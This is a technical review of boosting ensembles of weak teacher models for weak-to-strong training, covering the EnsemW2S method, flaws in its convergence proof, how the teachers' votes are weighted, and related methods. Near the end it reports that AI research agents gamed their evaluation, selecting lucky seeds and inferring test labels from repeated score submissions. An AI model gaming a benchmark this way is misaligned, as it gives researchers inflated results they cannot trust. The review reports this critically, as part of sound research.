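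Suppose the first teacher has the vote weight 0.81 from the example above, and the second has a weighted error of 50%, which gives it a vote weight of 0.41. The first teacher therefore counts for two thirds of the total and the second for one third. For the next token, their probabilities are as follows:

| Next token | First teacher | Second teacher | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "more" | 50% | 20% | 40% |
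| "less" | 30% | 70% | 43% |
| any other | 20% | 10% | 17% |

The second teacher narrowly wins here because it is more confident. In an ordinary AdaBoost vote, each teacher would put its full weight on its top token, and the first teacher would win every disagreement. Counting confidence means that even two teachers together may do better than either one alone, but it also gives an overconfident teacher more influence than its vote weight alone would.

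Because EnsemW2S draws the token at random, "less" is only slightly more likely than "more" to end up in the pseudo-label, and 17% of the time the draw would produce some other token. The weighted error in training depends only on each teacher's single prediction for a token, so it doesn't reflect this randomness.

Agrawal and colleagues write in the first version of their paper that normalising the combined probabilities reduces the risk of cascading errors, but normalising only makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ensemble can reduce early errors by being more accurate on each token, but once it chooses a wrong token, all the teachers have to continue from it. Running every teacher at every step also makes labelling slower or more demanding on hardware.

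The addition works only if all teachers use the same vocabulary. In these experiments they do, because every teacher in an ensemble starts from the same pretrained model. Models from different families usually split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities can't be added directly. This makes it harder in practice to combine teachers with different knowledge.

### Choosing among listed options

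All of the question-answering datasets in the experiments are multiple-choice, so EnsemW2S can use a listed option as the pseudo-label instead of the generated text. It can compare the text with each option and keep the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood. Agrawal and colleagues use the same measure to compare the correct option with the wrong ones when they test a model's accuracy.

The negative log-likelihood of an option is the sum of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token given the question and the option's earlier tokens. Suppose the options are "more friction" and "less friction". If the model gives "more" a probability of 0.5 and then "friction" 0.8, the option has a probability of 0.4 and a negative log-likelihood of 0.92. If the figures for "less friction" are 0.3 and 0.9, its probability is 0.27 and its negative log-likelihood is 1.31,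 so the model's answer is "more friction". A plain sum tends to favour short options because each extra token can only increase it, so evaluation software often divides by length.

This step turns even a strange or badly worded answer into one of the listed options, so the experiments hardly test the problems that make generated text difficult for boosting. For example, the student never has to learn from a long answer that went wrong halfway through. Agrawal and colleagues say they chose datasets with fairly short outputs and listed options because of the cost of running several models. For tasks without options, they propose using the generated text directly as the pseudo-label, but it is an open question how well that works for an essay, a proof or a program.

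Boosting targets token errors, so it can also raise token accuracy without helping the teacher choose the right option, which is what matters for the student. On QuaRTz, boosting raised the token accuracy of the 70-million-parameter Pythia teacher from about 18% to 26%, but the teacher's accuracy in choosing between the two options stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

### Alternatives within the method

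Agrawal and colleagues tested a few changes to the design. Combining the teachers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, brought no improvement. Adding logits is roughly equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a single teacher can nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. If two teachers with equal weight give a token 50% and 0.001%, adding probabilities results in 25%, whereas adding logits results in about 0.2% before rescaling. Later teachers train mostly on tokens that earlier ones missed and may be unreliable on the rest, which could explain why it helps not to let one of them rule out a token.

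Adding probabilities also means that only the ratios of the vote weights matter, because rescaling removes their overall size. Adding logits with vote weights of around 10 would make the combined distribution extremely sharp unless one scaled the weights down first.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested grouping neighbouring tokens into sliding windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. All window lengths performed similarly for the Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and they chose the simplest, a window of one. With the larger model, some ensembles did worse than a single teacher.

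They also tried one weight per answer instead of one per token and got worse results, which they attribute to a less accurate measure of error. This is plausible, since an answer with one wrong token would count the same as one that is wrong throughout. A teacher that gets 80% of tokens right, with independent errors, would get only 11% of ten-token answers entirely right. But the result is a little surprising because, in the window test, a 16-token window did about as well as a one-token window, even though many answers in these datasets are only a few words long and fit entirely inside it. This is probably because the windows affected only which tokens the procedure sampled and left the error calculation unchanged.

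None of these tests compares the new vote-weight formula with the multi-class one, even though the new formula is the main change to the boosting algorithm. Such a comparison would take little compute with the smaller Pythia models and would also help to explain the unusually large vote weights.

### Residuals and other ways to combine models

EnsemW2S records only whether a teacher got a token right. When reweighting, it treats a teacher that gives the correct token a probability of 45% and another token 46% the same as a teacher that gives the correct token 1%. Gradient boosting uses more of this information through the residual, usually the difference between the correct answer and the ensemble's prediction so far. The residual for the correct token would be 0.55 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

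*LLMBoost* (2025), a more recent method for boosting language models, is closer to this approach. It defines a residual for every vocabulary entry at every token position. It combines models by adding their logits, with a scaling coefficient for each model, whereas EnsemW2S adds probabilities. This doesn't contradict Agrawal and colleagues' result, because a model that learns to correct the ensemble's scores has a different role from one that trains separately on reweighted tokens.

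Other methods combine language models without boosting them. Agrawal and colleagues describe Co-LLM as a method in which a base model learns whether to write each token itself or leave it to an assistant model. This suits models that already have different specialities. Agrawal and colleagues also contrast EnsemW2S with voting and debate methods that need an additional reward model or judge to select the best output. In weak-to-strong training, a reliable judge would be a better supervisor than the weak teachers, and the setup assumes that nobody has one. EnsemW2S needs only the labelled examples that the teachers already train on.

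## Whether boosting's guarantee holds for language models

For yes-or-no questions, the training error of AdaBoost's combined vote provably shrinks exponentially as long as every model beats guessing by some margin. In Theorem 1 of their 2025 revision, Agrawal and colleagues claim that EnsemW2S's training error also falls exponentially as teachers join the ensemble, provided that each new teacher's weighted error ε is below ε_pre, the pretrained model's error. The published proof doesn't establish this, because a quantity that has to be below 1 is always above 1. The claim is still true if the pretrained model predicts at least half of the training tokens correctly, but otherwise it can be false.

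### The error in the proof

After raising the weights of the missed tokens in each round, EnsemW2S divides all the weights by their new total, Z. Theorem 1 uses the Z values of all the rounds as its bound:

training error < Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T

AdaBoost's bound is also a product with one factor per round, and such a product shrinks only if its factors are below 1. In Agrawal and colleagues' method, a positive α makes the factor Z greater than 1, because the missed tokens gain weight and the others keep theirs, so the total rises above 1. The paper incorrectly states that Z < 1 requires a positive α, though its appendix contains the correct formula, Z = (1 − ε)/(1 − ε_pre), which is above 1 exactly when ε is below ε_pre.

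Suppose the pretrained model misses 60% of the tokens and a new teacher misses 40%. Then Z is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five such rounds give a product of about 7.6, which is useless as a bound on an error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1. Better teachers make the bound even looser, since a teacher with 10% error has a Z of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25.

The final result looks right only because a minus sign appears in the last step. The appendix defines γ = ε_pre − ε, the teacher's advantage over the pretrained model, and K = 1/(1 − ε_pre). With these definitions Z equals 1 + Kγ, which is at most e^(Kγ). So far this is correct, but e^(Kγ) grows as the teachers improve. The appendix then concludes:

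training error ≤ exp(−(K − 1)(γ₁ + … + γ_T))

The minus sign first appears in this formula. In the example, the formula gives an upper limit of 22% on the training error after five rounds, while the earlier steps give only limits above 100%.

The proof has other problems. It raises Z to the power 1/ε_pre and later assumes this exponent is below 1, which is impossible because ε_pre is an error rate. It also relies on an identity, attributed to earlier work by Zhu and co-authors, that links the exponential penalty to the product of the Z values. In the example, the penalty after one round is 1.09, but the identity gives 1.97. Some mistakes may be typos, but correcting the exponent doesn't produce the minus sign.

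The theorem's "training error" is the sum of the teachers' individual errors, each multiplied by that teacher's vote weight, not the error of the combined vote. Adding a teacher can never reduce this sum, because the vote weights are positive. In the ten-example AdaBoost case, the sum would be 0.62, even though the three models together got every example right. Later in the appendix, the same symbol stands for the share of tokens that the vote gets wrong, which is the quantity of interest.

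Agrawal and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It has the same theorem and proof steps, so the proof is still flawed.

### A bound that does hold

In AdaBoost, the sum of the updated weights before normalization, Z, stays below 1 because the update lowers some weights as well as raising others. EnsemW2S only raises weights, so its Z is larger, but this can be corrected for.

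For each training token, let M be the total vote weight of the teachers that missed it. The product of the Z values is exactly the average of e^M over all the training tokens. This average can't be below 1, which is another way to see why the original proof fails. But if the vote gets a token wrong, some wrong token received at least as much support as the right one, so M is at least half of the total vote weight. One can therefore divide the product by e raised to half the total vote weight, and the result is still at least as large as the vote's training error. After simplifying, each round contributes this factor:

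√(ε(1 − ε) / (ε_pre(1 − ε_pre)))

The vote's training error is at most the product of these factors. If ε_pre is 1/2, this bound is the same as AdaBoost's. The table compares the factor with Z for a few error rates.

| ε_pre | Teacher's ε | Z | Corrected factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 50% | 5.00 | 1.67 |

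If ε_pre is 50% or less, the condition in Theorem 1 is enough, because the factor is below 1 whenever ε is below ε_pre. If ε_pre is higher, a teacher that meets this condition may still make too many errors, because ε must also be below 1 − ε_pre. For example, if the pretrained model misses 90% of the tokens, each teacher's error must be below 10%.

The bound may have limited relevance to the actual experiments. The vote weights listed for the Pythia teachers appear to come from the older multi-class formula, which is equivalent to setting ε_pre to 1 − 1/c for c classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the teachers would then need a weighted error below 0.002%. The bound also applies to a vote where each teacher votes for its top token, while EnsemW2S adds up the teachers' probabilities and samples a token.

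When ε_pre is above 50%, boosting's guarantee is unproven and can also fail. Suppose there are ten training tokens, five that should be "more" and five that should be "less", and the pretrained model gets six of them wrong. Suppose also that training can only produce a teacher that always answers "more" or one that always answers "less".

The first teacher answers "more" to all ten questions. Its error is 50%, which is below the 60% limit, so it passes. Reweighting then puts 60% of the weight on the tokens it missed, so a teacher that always answers "less" has an error of 40% and also passes. The next reweighting puts 60% of the weight on the "more" tokens, so a copy of the first teacher passes with an error of 40%, and the two can alternate forever. But the ensemble always gives the same answer to all ten questions, so its training error stays at 50% however many teachers it has.

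This is an extreme case, since a language model normally takes the question into account. But a small model may partly ignore the question and prefer whichever answer is common in its training data. Some boosting rounds could then mostly shift this preference back and forth.

### What multi-class boosting requires

When there are only two possible answers, boosting works if the weak learner beats guessing on every reweighting of the data, but with more answers, beating guessing in plain accuracy is not enough. In the ten-token example, one of the two teachers has an accuracy of at least 50% on any reweighting, far above the 0.002% that guessing would achieve with 50,000 tokens, but no vote between them works.

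Mukherjee and Schapire worked out a suitable replacement in *A theory of multiclass boosting* (2011). Their "edge-over-random" conditions still compare the model with a random player, but by cost instead of accuracy. Mistakes can have different costs, as long as the right answer never costs more than a wrong one. In a simple version, which *Logistic Regression* (2018) uses for examples that arrive one at a time, the player chooses every answer with the same probability, except that the right one gets γ more. For any such costs, the weak learner has to find a model whose average cost is no higher than the player's.

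The two teachers fail this test. Suppose the penalty is 1 for confusing "more" with "less" and zero for any other mistake. On one question of each kind, either teacher has a total penalty of 1. If there are three possible answers, the random player makes that mistake less than a third of the time on each question, so its expected total penalty is below 2/3. With 50,000 possible answers, its expected penalty is almost zero.

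If a set of weak classifiers meets any one of the edge-over-random conditions, some combination of them is highly accurate, and every set that boosting can turn into an accurate classifier meets at least one of the conditions. So beating random guessing is enough, but only if the comparison covers all the ways of assigning costs.

EnsemW2S checks much less than this. Each round, it calculates only the weighted share of missed tokens, treating all wrong tokens alike. Its baseline is a pretrained model's error, which changes with the weights, whereas a random guess between two answers is right half the time under any weights. EnsemW2S measures this baseline, ε_pre, once, on equal weights, and compares it with teachers' errors on weights that increasingly favour difficult tokens. A later teacher could therefore have a weighted error above ε_pre and still do better than the pretrained model would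 on the same weights, or have an error below ε_pre and do worse.

Replacing this check with an edge-over-random condition would be difficult. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) points out that Mukherjee and Schapire's framework assumes the weak learner minimises a complicated loss that is very different from ordinary classification error. Fine-tuning code would have to support such a loss, with costs that change from round to round.

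In 2021, Brukhim and co-authors proved that, for a broad but restricted set of boosting algorithms in a similar framework, the resources required must grow polynomially with the number of classes. This is a serious obstacle if every token in a vocabulary is a class. Brukhim and co-authors presented efficient methods in two 2023 papers. One of the papers, *Multiclass Boosting*, returns to a simple condition, "better-than-random guess". The amount of data its algorithm needs and the number of times it calls the weak learner don't depend on the number of classes. The condition also has an empirical version, because it is very hard to check that a learner succeeds on every possible distribution of examples.

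These results show that a very large number of classes doesn't rule out boosting, but they don't apply to EnsemW2S, which uses a different algorithm and tests a different condition. A token-level version of the 2023 algorithm would start from a valid theorem, but its teachers would still have to meet the theorem's condition in every round.

### Treating tokens as independent

Agrawal and colleagues assume in their proof that tokens are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each answer token, together with the text before it, is a separate random draw from the same source. Real answers don't fit this assumption, because only a few words can plausibly follow a phrase like "the ice melts", and two questions about the same passage often have related answers.

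The corrected bound on training error does not require tokens to be independent, because it follows from algebra on a fixed list of tokens. Independence matters when extending the guarantee from training tokens to new ones. A second theorem in the appendix adapts AdaBoost's margin bound to tokens. This bound is the sum of the share of training tokens with small margins and a complexity term, which shrinks as the number of training tokens n grows.

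When tokens depend on each other, n overstates the amount of evidence. If each answer has ten tokens and the first practically determines the rest, a thousand answers contain ten thousand tokens but provide only about as much evidence as a thousand independent examples. The complexity term is then about three times as large as the formula gives.

Even with independent tokens, this term is far too large to be useful. It grows with d, the VC dimension, which measures how many examples a type of model can fit regardless of how they are labelled. For neural networks, d is usually at least roughly the number of parameters. If d is 70 million, there are a generous 100,000 answer tokens and the other constants are 1, the term is about 90, but it must be below 1 to limit an error rate. Such bounds are often too loose even for neural networks that do well on new data, so this isn't evidence against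 the teachers.

The second theorem's estimate of the small-margin share reuses the formula with the unexplained minus sign. The theory for AdaBoost divides margins by the total vote weight, but this theorem doesn't, so multiplying every vote weight by ten would make its margins ten times as large without changing any predictions. Agrawal and colleagues' argument doesn't support their conclusion that enough rounds or enough data can make the test error "arbitrarily small".

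Labelling also breaks the "identically distributed" half of the assumption. During labelling, the teachers continue from text the ensemble has generated, including its mistakes, and their training error wasn't measured on such text.

### From easy training questions to hard new ones

Even if both theorems held fully, they would apply only to new questions from the same source as the training questions. In an easy-to-hard split, those questions are easy, but the teachers have to label hard ones.

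In the yes-or-no experiments, where AdaBoost's training bound is valid, the first GPT-2 teacher got nearly all of its easy training questions right but did worse than guessing on the hard ones. Boosting on easy questions can't guarantee a better result, however many rounds it runs, because the algorithm never sees a hard question with its answer. A theorem about hard questions would need another assumption about how they relate to easy ones, for example that a teacher that has learned the right rule for easy questions can apply it to hard ones. The experiments are meant to test something close to this, so assuming it would be circular.

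### Using the method without the guarantee

The failed proof isn't evidence that EnsemW2S doesn't work, because the measured accuracies don't depend on the theorem. Many useful training methods for neural networks have no guarantee. A valid proof wouldn't have settled much either, since AdaBoost has one for yes-or-no questions and the boosted GPT-2 Large teacher still finished slightly below the single model in one run.

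The failure matters more when deciding whether to run further rounds. If Theorem 1 were right, adding a teacher with a weighted error below ε_pre should lower the training error. In the ten-token example, every teacher passes this test, but none lowers the training error. For pretrained models that miss more than half of the tokens, it would be safer to use ordinary AdaBoost's 50% error limit and its vote weight. This would preserve the training guarantee, although it would probably reject many of the smallest teachers. A simpler check is to calculate the combined vote's training error after each round, which takes little extra work because the correct answers are available.

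In practice, Agrawal and colleagues choose the number of teachers, up to five, by accuracy on a separate validation set. This is sensible and doesn't depend on the theorem. However, the validation set matches the training distribution, so in an easy-to-hard split it consists of easy questions, and the number of teachers that works best on them may not be the best for labelling hard ones.

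## How the teachers' votes are weighted

An ensemble can weight its teachers' votes equally or, as in boosting, according to each teacher's training error. A more recent option is to learn the weights while the student trains. Boosted votes did much better than equal ones in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, but the weights themselves may have contributed little to the difference.

### Equal and boosted votes

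Agrawal and colleagues tested equal votes using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters as teachers. They gave each of five teachers a vote weight of 1 and measured how often the ensemble chose the right option. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter teachers on a random split. Math-mc is a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions.

| Dataset | One teacher | Five teachers, equal votes | Boosted ensemble |
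|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.02% | 52.75% | 57.04% |
| QuaRTz | 81.25% | 76.02% | 85.20% |
| Math-mc | 61.74% | 56.3% | 64.00% |

Equal voting scored 1.3 to 5.4 points lower than a single teacher, while boosting scored 2.3 to 4.0 points higher. On QuaRTz, boosting scored nine points higher than equal voting.

The boosted and equal-vote ensembles can also differ in size, because Agrawal and colleagues chose the number of boosted teachers on validation data but always used five for the equal vote. Only the boosted ensemble could leave out later teachers that did more harm than good, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. A fair test would keep the same teachers and change only the weights of their votes, which would take little compute because the teachers already exist.

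It is also unclear how the five teachers were trained, since α sets the token weights for the next round as well as the vote. Setting it to 1 in both places would multiply the weight of each missed token by about 2.7 per round and produce different teachers, while setting it to 1 only in the vote would leave the boosted teachers unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues describe the baseline as similar to bagging, but an average of five independently trained models is unlikely to score five points below one of them. The drop makes more sense if the later teachers were trained on reweighted data and were worse than the first on ordinary questions.

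With the 1.5-billion-parameter teachers on the random split, equal voting gained only 1.0 point on ARC, 0.1 on QuaRTz and nothing on Math-mc. Boosting gained 2.3 points on QuaRTz and 2.2 on Math-mc, but 0.4 on ARC, slightly less than equal voting.

On the easy-to-hard split, equal voting scored within 1.3 points of a single teacher in five of the six cases. The exception was the larger model on QuaRTz, which fell from 80.99% to 76.02%. The lower figure is identical to its score on the random split, so it may be a copying error. The Math-mc figures are more clearly inconsistent. The single 3-billion-parameter teacher scores 50.16% on hard questions in the equal-vote comparison but 33.00% in the main results, where the boosted ensemble scores 37.00%. The main results list the same two scores for college mathematics questions from another benchmark, so someone probably copied them into the wrong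 row.

### What the published vote weights suggest

Agrawal and colleagues list vote weights for the Pythia teachers but not for the Qwen teachers. Nearly all the listed weights lie between 9 and 12. For each of 60 combinations of teacher, student, dataset and split, they give one weight for the single teacher and one for the boosted ensemble. The two weights differ by less than 0.6 in 55 of these combinations.

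With the 410-million-parameter teacher on the easy-to-hard split of ARC, for example, one pair is 9.24 and 8.67. If these were the weights of two teachers, the first would have 52% of the vote and the second 48%. The largest difference, between 9.38 and 10.98, would give them 46% and 54%. The paper doesn't explain the ensemble's figure, so it could also be an average over rounds. The first example has two teachers, so if 8.67 is their average weight, the second teacher's weight is 8.10 and the vote is still only 53% to 47%. An average over more teachers could hide larger differences.

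The teachers' votes therefore appear to have almost equal weight already, and making the weights exactly equal should hardly change the pseudo-labels. If the Qwen weights are similar, they can't explain a nine-point gap on QuaRTz, and most of it would have to come from the number of teachers or how they were trained.

The chosen ensemble sizes also suggest that an equal vote that always includes five teachers is at a disadvantage, if the Qwen teachers behave like the Pythia ones. Across the 15 pairs of Pythia teacher and student, the boosted ensemble had five teachers in only one case and two teachers in six. The 15 sizes are the same for both datasets and both splits, which is hard to explain if a separate validation set decided each one.

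Large α values have little effect on a vote when they are all similar, but they greatly affect training. Under the published update rule, an α of 10 multiplies the weight of each token the teacher missed by e¹⁰ (about 22,000), so the second teacher trains almost entirely on the first one's mistakes. If the second teacher also has an α of 10, tokens that both missed each weigh 22,000 times as much as tokens that only one missed. The third teacher then learns almost only from tokens that neither of the others could predict. By the fifth round, many of the tokens that still have substantial weight may be unpredictable.

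Training like this would make the teachers very different from one another, which can help an ensemble, but it would also make the later teachers unreliable on ordinary tokens. This could explain why a few boosted teachers improve on one, while five with equal votes do worse. If so, any gain comes mainly from training on earlier mistakes and stopping at the right number of teachers, and the vote weights contribute little. This explanation is an inference from the published tables, and it assumes that the code uses the listed weights in the update rule as written. Testing the boosted teachers with equal votes at every ensemble size would show whether it is right.

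### Learning the weights with the student

Boosting fixes the vote weights before the teachers label anything, so in an easy-to-hard split the weights reflect only errors on easy questions. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that future work replace the AdaBoost combination with a more adaptive method.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) proposes RAVEN, a method in which the student learns from a weighted combination of several weak teacher models. The weights are learned along with the student's parameters, so a teacher's influence can change during training.

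RAVEN is designed for distribution shift, where a model is used on data that differ from its training data. Jeon and colleagues found that ordinary weak-to-strong training fails under such shifts and often leaves the student worse than its teachers. They tested RAVEN on image classification, text classification and preference alignment (training a model to give the answers people prefer). RAVEN outperformed the alternatives by more than 30% on out-of-distribution tasks and did at least as well as existing methods on in-distribution tasks.

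A student that learns the weights this way could give the most weight to the teacher whose labels are easiest to fit. A teacher that consistently makes one simple mistake may be easier to fit than one that is usually right for complicated reasons. Jeon and colleagues found that RAVEN gave higher weights to more accurate teachers, so this doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in their tests. The problem could be harder to avoid with boosted teachers, which start as copies of one model and may all share the same simple mistake.

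RAVEN and boosting could in principle be used together, with boosting producing the teachers and a learned combination replacing their fixed votes. If the published Pythia vote weights are typical, the weighting could be improved, because nearly equal votes make little use of any differences in the teachers' reliability.

### Why the most accurate teacher may not deserve the largest vote

A student doesn't necessarily inherit all of a teacher's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the best vote weights depend on the errors that remain after the student's training. If the student filters out most of a less accurate teacher's mistakes, that teacher can deserve a larger vote than a more accurate one.

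They prove this for a linear student trained with squared error. In the simplest case, the student can represent only certain patterns, and training removes everything else from the labels. Let the vote weights w₁ to w_m sum to 1. The student's error is then:

student error = A + the sum of wᵢwⱼΓᵢⱼ over all pairs of teachers i and j

A is the error the student would have if it trained on true labels. Γᵢⱼ is the average product of the errors the student inherits from teachers i and j, and the sum includes each teacher paired with itself. The formula for the ensemble's error has no A and uses the teachers' full errors instead of the inherited ones. The weights that make the ensemble most accurate can therefore differ from those that make the student most accurate.

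Suppose teacher 1 has a squared error of 1, all of which the student inherits. Teacher 2 has a squared error of 10, but the student inherits only 0.1 of it. If their errors are unrelated, these are the results of three ways to weight them:

| Weighting | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Ensemble's error | Error the student inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the ensemble | 91% | 9% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
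| Equal votes | 50% | 50% | 2.75 | 0.28 |
| Best for the student | 9% | 91% | 8.27 | 0.09 |

The most accurate ensemble passes on nine times as much error to the student as the ensemble with the best weights for the student, and even equal votes would pass on less. This ratio grows without limit as the inherited part of teacher 2's error approaches zero. Li and Cai prove in general that weighting teachers by their raw errors can make the ratio arbitrarily large. The absolute loss stays bounded in their construction, so the ratio is large because the best student inherits almost no error.

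Boosting weights the teachers' votes by their training error, not by their error on the questions they will label. RAVEN tends to give accurate teachers more weight, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that its weights are the best ones for the student.

Finding the right weights is difficult without correct answers. Li and Cai construct two situations with opposite true answers but the same two teachers' predictions and the same trained students. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations. Disagreements between teachers show how their errors differ, but not the errors they share, and those also affect the best weights. Any method that learns vote weights from pseudo-labels alone must therefore assume something about the teachers.

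A few correct labels for the target questions can supply the missing information. For m teachers, the choice of weights depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, so five teachers leave at most four. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed depends on these unknowns and not on the size of the student's representation. This is encouraging for an easy-to-hard split, where the labels would be correct answers to some of the hard questions. People might be able to provide them for difficult exam questions, but this would be much harder for work that nobody can check.

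The theory requires the student's predictions to depend linearly on its training labels, so that training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing the predictions of separately trained students. Fine-tuning a neural network generally doesn't meet this condition, so the theory doesn't directly cover fine-tuned language models. The broader concern still applies, because Burns and colleagues found that larger language-model students copied fewer of their teacher's errors. Measuring the student's accuracy under several sets of vote weights would be a more direct test than measuring the ensemble's accuracy, but it would require training a new student for each set.

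### Weighting examples instead of teachers

A teacher may be good at biology and poor at physics, so a single vote weight would not describe its reliability well. Several methods from 2026 instead estimate the reliability of individual labels.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge the individual steps of an argument about a biological question, such as how switching off one gene affects another. Some of the labellers it learns from are language models that judge each step directly. Others try to complete the argument from that step and check how often they reach the right final answer. All labellers have an equal vote, but how strongly they agree determines how training uses the label.

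The agreement score is 1 minus the variance of the votes. With five labellers, it is 1 if they all agree, 0.84 if they split four to one and 0.76 if they split three to two. A second score averages this number over the 20 most similar steps. Chan and colleagues sort the steps into four groups by whether each score is high or low, then choose about equal numbers of training examples from each. They can also exclude a group from training. They report competitive results with fewer labelled steps. However, the labellers work with the true final answer, which a weak teacher wouldn't normally have.

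Agreement is a less reliable guide when teachers make the same mistakes. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) compared agreement with a learned estimate of reliability. In the ensemble baseline, the student trained only on questions where two weak teachers agreed. The researchers' method used one teacher and a small neural network that predicted from the teacher's internal state whether each answer was right. They trained the network on labelled questions from one benchmark and applied it to five others. All methods kept the same number of examples.

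These are average accuracies on the five benchmarks for two of the eight students. The teachers were the smallest models in each family, with 1 billion parameters for OLMo2 and 0.6 billion for Qwen3.

| Training examples | OLMo2-13B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Two teachers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Learned filter, one teacher | 80.9% | 87.1% |
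| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Selecting the examples on which two teachers agreed worked better than random selection for five of the eight students but made the three largest Qwen3 students worse. The learned filter beat agreement for all eight. Boosting could still help, because the agreement baseline had only two teachers and used them to select examples, not to vote on labels. The result does show that a second teacher may be less useful than a better estimate of when the first one is right. The filter needs labelled questions, but boosted teachers are already trained on some, so one could train both on the same data and compare them. The filter became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

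In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, propose and test weak-to-strong methods for a total of 800 hours. Reweighting was also among the ideas the agents tried. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning. The experiments used only one weak teacher, so they tested reweighting and ensembles of students but not ensembles of teachers.

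One method with a PGR of 0.93 looks for a pattern in the student's internal states that seems to separate true from false answers. If this pattern agrees with the teacher's label, the example gets a high weight, which depends on the more confident of the two. If they disagree, the weight drops sharply. The method then resamples the training data by these weights, trains a student on it and adjusts the student further. It averages the predictions of 16 such students after removing outliers. The PGR was measured for the whole procedure, so it isn't clear how much the weights contributed.

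Boosting gives more weight to examples where a model disagrees with the label. With pseudo-labels, the disagreement may only mean that the teacher was wrong, so applying AdaBoost's update to the student could concentrate its training on the teacher's mistakes.

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, updates its estimate of the teacher's reliability during training. It first estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, using features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the untrained student agrees. It combines this estimate with the student's own prediction to produce a corrected label. After the student trains on the corrected labels, the method uses the student's new predictions to help re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and the cycle runs twice.

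These scores are probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked, and some exploited this by selecting lucky random seeds or working out individual test labels from changes in the score. Wen and colleagues also tried the second method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

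## Results on science-question classification

Two research groups have tested boosted teachers on SciQ. In both studies, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, so guessing scores 50%. Both groups boosted GPT-2 teachers with ordinary AdaBoost. A group at Beijing Jiaotong University found almost no benefit from boosting, while Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of "up to 14%", though that figure depends heavily on how they calculated it.

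### Bagging and boosting GPT-2 teachers

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang and colleagues paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. The teachers trained on 10,000 of these pairs and labelled another 10,000 for the student. The test set had 2,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point.

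The researchers varied the bagged teachers by training them on different samples of the data, different subsets of the features in the model's output layer, or the outputs of different hidden layers. Of the sampling methods, full-size samples drawn with replacement worked best, and accuracy levelled off after about ten models. For boosting, they ran three rounds of AdaBoost or gradient boosting.

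| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | GPT-2 Medium student | GPT-2 Large student | GPT-2 XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 (bagging experiment) | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 bagged GPT-2 models | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT-2 (boosting experiment) | 68.5% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| AdaBoost, three GPT-2 models | 68.6% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| Gradient boosting, three GPT-2 models | 69.5% | 67.2% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
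| One GPT-2 Medium | 69.4% | – | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| 7 bagged GPT-2 Medium models | 71.4% | – | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| 13 layers of GPT-2 Medium | 71.9% | – | 72.1% | 73.1% |

AdaBoost improved the teacher by 0.1 points, or two test pairs out of 2,000, but all three students did slightly worse than before. Gradient boosting improved the teacher by one point, but only the GPT-2 Large student benefited.

The results are weak evidence that bagging works better than boosting. Bagging showed larger gains, with 2.0 to 2.8 points for the teachers and up to 1.9 for the students. However, the single GPT-2 teacher scored 66.1% in the bagging experiment and 68.5% in the boosting experiment, although the setup was meant to be the same. This difference is nearly as large as the gain from bagging 17 models. Compared with the 68.5% baseline, the bagged GPT-2 teachers gain only 0.4 points, and all three kinds of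 GPT-2 ensemble score within a point of each other.

AdaBoost went wrong because each model it added was less accurate than the last. The first scored 68.5% on the test set, the second 63.8% and the third 52%, which is close to guessing. Accuracy fell more slowly with gradient boosting, from 69.2% for the first model to 54.2% for the fifth. The training loss of the second and third AdaBoost models barely fell. Sang and colleagues think the reweighting made these models concentrate on a minority of difficult examples that don't represent the dataset. Agrawal and colleagues' GPT-2 teachers didn't have this problem on a random split, where the later models fit their reweighted data about as well as the first fit the original data.

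Sang and colleagues had more success when they gave the teacher background knowledge for each question. The teacher, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with no training on SciQ, read this text, written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, before judging the answer. This raised the teacher's accuracy from 67.6% to 74.9% and a 7-billion-parameter student's from 82.6% to 84.8%. Combining the labels from 11 such runs added 1.9 points for the teacher but only 0.3 for the student. An equal vote across the teacher's last three layers was less accurate than the last layer alone (71.7% compared with 74.9%) because the two earlier layers were much less accurate.

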